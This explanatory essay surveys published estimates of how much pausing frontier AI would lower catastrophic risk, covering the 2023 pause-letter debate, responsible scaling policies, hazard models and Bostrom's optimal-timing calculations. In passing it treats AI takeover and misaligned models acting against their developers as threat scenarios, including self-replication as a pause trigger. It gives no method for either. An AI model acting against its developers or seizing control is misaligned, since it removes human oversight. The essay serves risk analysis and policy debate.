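# How much would pausing frontier AI reduce catastrophic risk? The published estimates

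## What an estimate of a pause's effect has to measure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause is a halt to training or developing systems more capable than those that exist, for a fixed term or until some condition is met. Researchers and campaigners have argued over the idea since at least 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. Supporters fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI. Opponents reply that a pause would leave the technology to less careful developers, or delay its benefits for little gain in safety.

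In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

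Far fewer people have said how much a pause of a given length would lower the chance of catastrophe. The answer is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of the pause = P(catastrophe without the pause) − P(catastrophe with the pause)

The baseline risk is the probability of a catastrophe without the pause. If the baseline risk is 20 percent and the risk with a pause is 18 percent, the pause reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. A badly designed pause could raise the risk, which would make the reduction negative.

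Both probabilities have to cover the years after the pause as well as the pause itself. A one-year pause that only delays the same catastrophe from 2030 to 2031 hasn't prevented it, but would look like a success in an estimate that stopped at the end of 2030. Both probabilities also need a definition of the catastrophe. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026, gives possible markers of an irreversible AI takeover that range from the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center to the death of more than a billion people. Those two events might happen years apart.

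Much of the public argument concerns only the baseline. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a forum post from June 2024, objects to this. It puts the baseline at 70 percent, but points out that a five-year pause would be worth having even if it only lowered the risk from 5 percent to 4. The 5 and 4 percent figures are hypothetical, but the logic is sound. A high baseline makes a large reduction possible, but it does not show that a pause would achieve one.

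### The terms of the pause

People who disagree about "a pause" often have different policies in mind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of a 2023 debate, the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. An estimate of a pause's effect means little unless its author specifies which activity stops, for how long, at what stage of AI development, who complies, what work continues, and how development resumes.

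Proposals differ on which activity a pause would stop. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The AI Futures Project describes a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce this halt by requiring companies to use all their compute (chips and computing time) to serve customers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even then, engineers could keep making models cheaper to run, and companies could prepare training data in advance.

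The length of the pause also varies, from six months to a delay until 2040, and the effect of each month depends on when it comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study that system rather than weaker precursors. Under the assumptions in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a pause of a few months at that point could do more than one of the same length years earlier.

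A pause's effect can depend as much on the work that continues as on the work that stops. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a frontier laboratory, compares two 12-month pauses. In the first, all compute goes to customers, and Gan assumes that the laboratory keeps learning about safety at half its usual speed. In the second, the compute that capability research gives up goes to safety research, and the laboratory learns at a little over twice its usual speed. The second pause produces more than four times as much safety knowledge as the first.

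How long a pause can last depends on who complies. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so a purely American pause could last about a year at most before the lead was gone. An international agreement could last for years, perhaps decades. In Gan's model, the laboratory obeys the pause and the rival appears only as a fixed deadline. An estimate built this way is useful for describing a pause that works as intended, but it is not a forecast of what a real treaty or statute would achieve. A pause's effect also depends on how it ends. Development could resume gradually under supervision, or the agreement could collapse and developers could rush to use the chips that piled up in the meantime.

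### Points, percentages and hazard

Suppose a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever the baseline. The reduction is then 7.5 percentage points from a baseline of 75 percent, 2 points from 20 percent, and 0.4 points from 4 percent. Two researchers could therefore agree on the proportional reduction and still publish estimates in percentage points that differ almost twentyfold.

Published baselines range from 5 to 75 percent. The AI Futures Project uses 75 percent in a worked example, for AI development at full speed. *Pause For Thought* gives about 20 percent for AI destroying the world. Gan cites 25 percent from a group of forecasters for a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These figures do not all describe the same event or period, which is another reason not to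 subtract one author's number from another's.

Several of the models work with hazard instead of probability. The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Added up over a period, it gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later months add risk only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The gap widens as H grows. An H of ln 4, about 1.39, corresponds to a probability of 75 percent, and the probability can't exceed 1 however large H becomes.

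Better safety methods plausibly reduce the danger at every later moment by some fraction. That reduces the cumulative hazard, H, by the same fraction, but it reduces the probability of catastrophe, P, by a smaller fraction. Halving a hazard of 1.39 lowers the probability from 75 to 50 percent, a relative cut of a third, whereas halving the hazard behind a 5 percent risk cuts the probability by almost exactly half.

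*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a cut of about 63 percent in cumulative hazard. It then applies the same cut in hazard to other baselines.

| Baseline risk | Risk with the pause | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 62% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 | 62% |
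| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 | 60% |
| 60% | 28.7% | 31.3 | 52% |
| 75% | 40% | 35 | 47% |
| 90% | 57.2% | 32.8 | 36% |

The same belief about safety research can therefore imply a reduction of anywhere from 3 to 35 percentage points, depending on the starting risk. The reduction is smaller when that risk is 90 percent than when it is 75 percent, because when the danger is great enough, removing most of it still leaves catastrophe likely.

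### State risk and step risk

Whether waiting helps depends on where the danger comes from. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with the standard distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

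Writers on AI apply the distinction between state and step hazards in two easily confused ways. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the arrival of superintelligence as the step and the world before it, with its asteroids and nuclear weapons, as the state. Gan applies both terms to AI. The state hazard is that a model already in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. The step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

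Gan's formula makes the consequences plain. Let F be the capability of the best system, v the speed at which it rises, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard rate is then

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × exp(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month and k the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Gaining one small unit of capability takes 1/v months. Leave safety knowledge out, and the danger of that unit is h/v + k. Speed has dropped out of the step term and remains only in the state term, so going slower adds state hazard and saves nothing.

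If a cumulative hazard of 1.39 is split evenly between state risk and step risk, and nobody learns anything about safety, halving the speed of development doubles the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 75 to about 88 percent. A full pause also raises the probability on these assumptions. It removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the step is just as dangerous when development resumes, and the existing models have had extra months in which they could cause a catastrophe.

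So in this model the case for a pause depends entirely on S. Gan supposes that a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months of it, before the most dangerous development begins, cut the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, or about 36 percent of its original level. Waiting adds 0.02, because the models in use at that stage are fairly harmless. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk. Gan chose the 8.3 percent to reproduce that risk, so the calculation is an illustration and not evidence for it. The 40 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, where it applies to a government cap on each company's risk. Treating the cap as a 12-month pause is Gan's own assumption.

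Waiting would carry a very different risk later in the same scenario. Just before AI overtakes the top human experts, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so freezing development there, with the latest model still running, would mean a risk of over 40 percent in the first month. This does not necessarily contradict Bostrom's preference for a late pause, because he has in mind a system that its developers have built but not yet deployed at scale. There is dispute over how dangerous such a system is while it remains in the laboratory, and different assumptions about that danger can reverse the conclusion about whether to pause late.

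### How a pause could lower or raise the risk

Most of the models represent a pause as reducing risk by allowing more safety research, and often they include no other way for it to do so. McAleese gives an early explicit guess that the risk would have been 50 percent if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and that it falls by about 1 percentage point for each year of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). McAleese calls the guess very uncertain.

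Institutions may also improve during a pause. According to the AI Futures Project, extra time would let companies protect their AI models from theft, governments train auditors, and society react to what is coming. The formulas include almost none of this, so a model in which safety research achieves little may understate a pause's effect.

Slower transitions are a third possibility, because developers who advance by small increments can find and fix faults in each system before building the next. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) links step hazard to destabilizing transitions during rapid jumps in capability, which suggests that speed itself is dangerous. But its formula has the same form as Gan's, so total step hazard depends on the distance covered, regardless of pace. If haste makes each step more dangerous, a slowdown would reduce risk by more than these models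 estimate.

An estimate also has to account for the ways a pause could backfire. Rivals may gain ground on those who pause, and the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to comply. Bostrom warns that work could go underground or move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or the military.

Other dangers persist during a pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting progress is not perfectly safe once any risky technology exists, because further progress may also bring the remedies. The added risk depends on which dangers one counts. McAleese puts the risk from natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a year's delay adds 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, while it is supposed to reduce the risk from AI by 1 point. Engineered pandemics and war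 are harder to assess. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, he thought in 2014 that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI.

A rushed restart could undo the gain if capability jumps suddenly instead of progressing gradually, as it would have without the pause. Bostrom also warns of political dangers, since a pause that comes too early may look pointless and discredit a later one, and a pause meant to be brief may become a permanent ban. A permanent ban would reduce the risk from AI for as long as it held, so Bostrom's objection to it is the loss of AI's benefits.

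### The kinds of evidence

The published estimates begin with rough figures from the 2023 debate, followed by formal models of the best time to launch superintelligence, economic models that weigh AI risk against growth and other dangers, and simulations of a pause while AI is automating AI research. Other estimates accompany specific slowdown plans or are individual researchers' views on what a year or two of delay would achieve. Conditional forecasts and expert surveys collect such judgments from many people. Research on compliance, how pauses end and the difficulty of alignment is relevant to the inputs of all these estimates.

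None of the published estimates is based on an observed outcome, because history will happen only once, with or without a pause. The AI Futures Project notes that evaluation after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible. The main input is the productivity of safety research, which Gan writes nobody has measured in units of hazard. Every estimate of a pause's effect therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much a month of that research reduces the hazard.

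## Numbers in the 2023 debate over a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023), published an open letter in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

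The Institute warned of machine-made propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilization. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter gives only one of the numbers an estimate needs, the length of the pause. It gives no probability of catastrophe, with or without a pause. A single probability would have been hard to state because the letter's worries include both propaganda and human extinction, and each would need its own.

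In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Institute argued that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. It conceded that the measures it wanted from governments, such as new regulators and a system of audits, would undoubtedly take longer, but said the pause would help by channeling political will toward them. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them. On this account, most of the benefit would come after the pause, through institutions that might or might not follow, which makes it especially hard to quantify.

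### Replies in the spring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign. In TIME on 29 March, he argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and called this the obvious outcome. He gave no percentage, but his words imply a baseline risk close to certainty.

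The figures in Yudkowsky's article are lengths of time. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, merely in the sense of not killing everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long. Six months is less than 2 percent of 30 years. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that his own far larger policy would create some chance of survival, but he did not estimate that chance.

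Some people who welcomed the letter expected little from the pause itself. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it would slow progress very little. Companies could go on collecting data, refining their techniques and connecting GPT-4 to other software. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 six months late, the model might also benefit from almost six months of further progress, so much of the delay would disappear on release. He supported the pause because it would give the laboratories practice at coordinating before they badly needed to.

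The critics were no more quantitative. The Institute's principle was that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. In June the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) objected that this demands nearly perfect foresight. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, some commenters feared that a pause would use up OpenAI's lead or help less ethical competitors. Another replied that such competitors would gain only if nobody enforced the pause on them. One commenter mentioned six months of lost lead, but this figure is again just the length of the pause.

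In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he had not signed the pause letter. He could complete a story that led from GPT-5 to the death of all carbon-based life, but he could also complete one in which AI saved the world, and he did not see why the first was obviously 1,000 or 1,000,000 times likelier. He mentioned these ratios only to doubt them, and they concern the baseline risk rather than the effect of a pause.

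### Karnofsky, Shah and the Debate Week

By autumn, estimates of the baseline risk had become more explicit. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a 10 to 90 percent risk that misaligned AI would end up running the world, or of a broadly similar outcome, if the trajectory at the time led to sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon. He also saw a more than 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, which he considered too soon for adequate protective measures. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

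Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause right away. This ideal pause would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the algorithms behind them, and the manufacture of the chips most useful for large training runs. It might last decades, perhaps interrupted by small, cautious advances.

He was much less sure about the pauses that governments might enact. He guessed that a US law against training beyond the level of the day's best models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. He guessed that a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn, with spotty enforcement and no effect on hardware. He had little confidence in either guess and did not estimate the size of the effect.

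In September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism brought writers together on the EA Forum, a discussion site, to debate pausing AI. The event's page, *AI Pause Debate Week*, describes the March letter as unlikely to stop AI development, though it had drawn substantial attention to the idea of slowing down. None of the participants defended a simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was so watered down that people had signed it to express support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

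Rohin Shah, whose essay was first credited to an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory, ranked the options assuming each could be achieved. He thought racing ahead at full speed would be worst, and that releasing systems step by step, watching for harms and fixing them, would be better. He could not decide whether an unconditional temporary pause, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, would be better or worse than the step-by-step approach.

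Shah considered a conditional pause much better than the step-by-step approach and clearly better than the unconditional ban. Laboratories would continue until standardized tests showed that a system was too risky, then stop until they could show that the harm would not arise. His example of a trigger was a system that could do 80 percent of the subtasks involved in copying itself without human help, with 80 percent reliability. Because such a pause would come later, researchers would have more powerful models to study. He also expected it to last longer, since clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will to stop. He tentatively preferred a permanent halt that also covered research and chip design, but set it aside as unrealistic.

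The ranking does not show how far apart these options are. Shah could imagine a conditional pause taking "a significant bite out of overall x-risk" (existential risk), depending on its details, but he did not quantify the reduction. In describing the temporary ban, he said the minimum resources needed to destroy the world might fall by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. A fixed limit on training would soon be out of date at that rate, but the figure does not measure how much risk the limit would remove.

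Elsewhere in the Debate Week, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, opposed even a global pause. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought drastic limits on computing power could delay transformative AI from about 2040 to 2070 at the latest. He also thought short, carefully tailored pauses could improve the chance of AI going well "by a lot".

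### A tenfold cut, and a reply to it

A numerical estimate of a policy's effect did appear in October, but it was for responsible scaling policies. The evaluation group METR had just described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer specifies how capable a system it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up until those measures improved. The policy is therefore a promise to pause under certain conditions. METR expected widespread adoption of good policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly, but did not say by how much.

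Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy "could cut risk dramatically if implemented effectively, perhaps a 10x reduction". He added that even then, people could reasonably complain about private companies causing a 1 percent risk of extinction. This suggests a baseline risk of around 10 percent, in which case the policies would reduce it by about 9 percentage points.

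Christiano explained the figure in the comments on his post. He assumed excellent implementation, with international coordination to regulate AI, and a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. On those assumptions, the tenfold cut reflects the probability that clear evidence of danger arrives before a catastrophe. The remaining risk comes mainly from cases in which the warning is too late. In the post, he put the probability that the first threshold in Anthropic's new policy would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent.

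Christiano believed that a global, lasting and effectively enforced pause, which also restricted the production of some computing hardware, would reduce the risk further. He gave no figure for this reduction, but by his other numbers it could be at most 1 percentage point, because good policies would already have cut the risk from 10 percent to 1. This fits his view that the policies would capture most of the benefit. He called the effect of pausing large training runs only in the West ambiguous, because developers might catch up faster later, with more hardware, and some of the work might move to laxer jurisdictions.

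One commenter called Christiano's tenfold cut, from 10 percent to 1, "wild". The commenter argued that outcomes depend mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that the difficulty is unlikely to fall in the range where a few more years of effort would make the difference. The commenter instead forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, "would reduce risk of AI catastrophe from ~60% to ~50%". That is a reduction of 10 percentage points, or 17 percent of the risk. Measured as cumulative hazard, the cut is about 24 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for Christiano's. The commenter withdrew the forecast in a note added in March 2026.

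Christiano replied that a world which had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would be making more than an ordinary effort. He put the gap between low and high effort at about three orders of magnitude, and thought AI systems might add several more. The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort had about a 5 percent chance of changing the outcome, then raised this to about 20 percent. The commenter also raised their estimate of how much the policies as a whole would reduce risk, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. From a baseline of 60 percent, a factor of 1.25 would leave a risk of 48 percent, while Christiano's factor of 10 would leave 6 percent. The commenter thought their biggest disagreement was over how much difference extra effort makes, and asked readers for analyses of how hard alignment is likely to be.

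The table sorts the main figures and phrases of 2023 by what they measure.

| Source | Baseline risk | Length of the pause | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | none | at least 6 months | none |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | near certain, no percentage | indefinite; safety may need 30 years | better than nothing |
| Mowshowitz | no overall figure | 6 months | very little on the pace of progress |
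| Karnofsky | 10–90% | possibly decades | none |
| Shah | none | until tests and safeguards allow | "a significant bite" |
| Astral Codex Ten | about 20% | short and carefully tailored | "by a lot" |
| Christiano | about 10%, by implication | as long as protective measures take | tenfold cut, from scaling policies |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | about 60% | a few years | down to about 50%, from a treaty |

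Hardly anyone estimated an effect, and none of these writers gave a figure for the six-month pause that the Institute requested. The two numbers in the last column are for policies that would need far more than six months and a great deal of international agreement.

### Why a high baseline was not enough

Many participants in the debate seem to have based their view of a pause directly on their estimate of the baseline risk. Astral Codex Ten quotes one participant, David Manheim, who concluded that people optimistic about alignment opposed pausing and that the disagreement was mostly about predictions. Shah, however, wrote that his opinion of pausing would not change if he became much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment, because what matters is whether a pause lets people do better than they otherwise would.

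A small calculation supports Shah. Suppose that dangerous AI is T years away, that safety research needs N years to be ready for it, and that a catastrophe follows whenever N is greater than T. The baseline risk is the probability that N is greater than T. A pause that delays AI by d years, while safety research continues, changes the outcome only if the research finishes during the extra time:

reduction in risk = P(T < N ≤ T + d)

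If T is 4 years, d is half a year, and N is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years, the baseline risk is 60 percent and the pause reduces it by 5 percentage points. Under the more pessimistic assumption that N is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 years, the baseline risk is 92 percent and the same pause reduces it by only 1 point.

Yudkowsky's position is an extreme case of this. If safety research needs thirty years and dangerous AI is close, a six-month pause will almost never change whether the research is finished in time, and it makes sense to ask for an indefinite halt instead. Real research has no such clear point of completion, though, and partial progress presumably helps too.

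The delay d might also have been much shorter than six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for training their next big models anyway, so a halt to training during that time would have stopped very little. If Mowshowitz was right that GPT-5 would have made up most of the delay, d would have been close to zero, and so would the reduction in risk from extra research time. The remaining argument for the pause, which the Institute and Mowshowitz both made, was that coordinating once would make later coordination easier. Nobody estimated how much easier, or how much risk later coordination would remove.

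### The six months after the letter

When Fortune covered the letter on 29 March, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI.

No pause followed. The six months ran out in late September, a few days after the Debate Week began and at almost the same time that METR published its account of responsible scaling policies. On 1 November, the radio program Marketplace reported in *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) that there had been no moratorium, though President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that week.

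No AI catastrophe followed either, but this is weak evidence against the letter. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the pause, had thought a model of GPT-5's generation was unlikely to threaten human existence. The pause was supposed to reduce the danger from later systems.

By October, Anthropic had its own responsible scaling policy. Christiano thought it made a pause more likely if the company could not put its protective measures in place quickly enough. The policy listed test results that would require stronger safeguards. It set no date for a pause, and the length of any pause would depend on how long those safeguards took to build.

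## Models of the best time to launch superintelligence

Nobody in the 2023 debate worked out how large a reduction in risk would justify a given delay. Bostrom takes up that question in his February 2026 working paper on optimal timing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them. On this view, a delay leads to deaths even if it makes the eventual launch safer, and the best launch date balances those deaths against the added safety.

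Bostrom's results are all shaped by his choices to count only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and to define catastrophe narrowly, as AI killing everyone. He notes that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher than his figures for extinction, because a misaligned superintelligence might take control and leave people alive.

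### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

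(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because 40 years is only about 3 percent of 1,400. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom replied to a reader that this does not make a 97 percent risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out important considerations, including the option to wait.

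### Adding safety progress

The second model includes that option. People die at a constant rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, until a successful launch, and at m₁ = 1/1,400 afterward. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year as safety research advances. After t years it is

p(t) = p₀ × exp(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

and the expected number of remaining years of life is

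E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)] / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × [1 − p(t)] / m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once. The table shows some of Bostrom's results.

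| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | at once | at once | at once | at once | 16.9 years |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

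One entry differs from Bostrom's published table, which gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. A commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research lowers it slowly. Faster research shortens the wait needed, but if research is very slow, waiting usually lowers the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. However, if the starting risk is 99 percent and research achieves nothing, the best policy is never to launch.

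The formula also fixes how much risk remains at the best launch date:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In this model, the best risk level at which to launch doesn't depend on the starting risk. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6 percent, whether it started at 20 percent or 80 percent. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only 1.4 percentage points if it started at 20 percent, but by 31 points if it started at 50 percent.

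The rate of safety progress is an input to the model, so these reductions are not forecasts. In this model, a one-year pause lowers the risk by p₀ × g, the starting risk times the annual rate of safety progress. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that is 0.2, 2, 10 or 18 percentage points at rates of 1, 10, 50 or 90 percent. Bostrom does not argue for any of these rates, and he calls some of the extreme values perhaps unrealistic. The model can show how much a pause would have to achieve to justify the lives lost by waiting, but it cannot predict whether a pause would achieve that much.

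### What a year of waiting has to achieve

A simpler version of the model makes the required achievement easy to calculate. The years people live before the launch are few compared with 1,400, so leave them out. The value of launching at time t is then proportional to the chance of living that long, multiplied by the chance of success:

V(t) ∝ exp(−mt) × [1 − p(t)]

Here m is the yearly death rate. Waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate m. It raises the second at a rate equal to the yearly fall in risk divided by the chance of success. Waiting therefore pays as long as

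(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > m

Waiting another year breaks even if it lowers the launch risk p by m(1 − p), where m is the annual death rate. As a share of the existing risk, that is m(1 − p)/p. With a death rate of 1 percent and a launch risk of 20 percent, another year of waiting has to remove 0.8 percentage points, or 4 percent of the risk. At a launch risk of 5 percent, it has to remove 0.95 points, or 19 percent of the risk. At 75 percent, it has to remove only 0.25 points, or about 0.3 percent of the risk.

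The requirement is so low at 75 percent risk partly because most of the people who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. At 5 percent, nearly all of them would have gone on to live very long lives without the delay, and there is little risk left for research to remove.

People who debate a slowdown sometimes use a rougher test, that delay is worthwhile only if each year lowers extinction risk by more than 1 percentage point. This is the same condition, but it sets m at 1 percent and omits the factor (1 − p). The test is nearly right when the risk is low, but its threshold is four times too high when the risk is 75 percent.

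Bostrom's own equations lead to a slightly different condition:

yearly fall in p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The extra term, m₁, credits the year people live while they wait, and accounts for only 0.07 percentage points. The death rate makes a much bigger difference, because Bostrom uses 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The next table gives the relative fall in risk that each version requires.

| Launch risk | Simplified, m = 1% | Simplified, m = 2.5% | Bostrom's equation, m₀ = 2.5% |
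|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 47.5% | 46.1% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 75% | 0.33% | 0.83% | 0.74% |

These are continuous rates, so the highest ones overstate how much the risk falls in a year. A continuous rate of 46.1 percent removes about 37 percent of the risk in twelve months. That agrees with the table of delays, where a starting risk of 5 percent justifies waiting if the risk falls by 50 percent a year but not if it falls by 10 percent.

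For a short pause, 1 percent is the more realistic annual death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the 8 billion alive. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths a year. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most come in old age. It therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of about three.

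With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is 8 months. Correcting the death rate to 1 percent, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the best delay to more than eight and a half years. A rate of 1 percent would be too low for a delay of many decades, because the people now alive would grow old, but it is a fair approximation over one decade.

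The same test applies to other estimates. McAleese guessed that the risk was 50 percent and would fall by 1 point a year. At a death rate of 1 percent, the risk must fall by half a point a year to justify waiting, so waiting is better under this guess. At a death rate of 2.5 percent, it must fall by almost 1.2 points a year, so launching is better. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, far more than the test requires at either death rate.

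### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which removes most of the value of later centuries, making launch less attractive. If safety research achieves nothing, the highest risk at which launching beats never launching drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

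Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Making it twice as good shortens the best delays again, but the effect has a limit. If risk starts above about 34 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once, because a short wait would still improve the overall odds of reaching that future.

The last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, so Bostrom gives extra years a diminishing value:

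u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 0.26

In this formula, x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life. The value of γ comes from health economics research, and it means that a tenfold increase in x makes a life about 5.5 times as valuable. The table shows how Bostrom's best delays change as he adds each assumption to the previous ones.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
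|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | at once | at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety research is fast, these value judgments hardly affect the best delay, which stays between three and four years if the initial risk is 50 percent. When research is slow, the same judgments can change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

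### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

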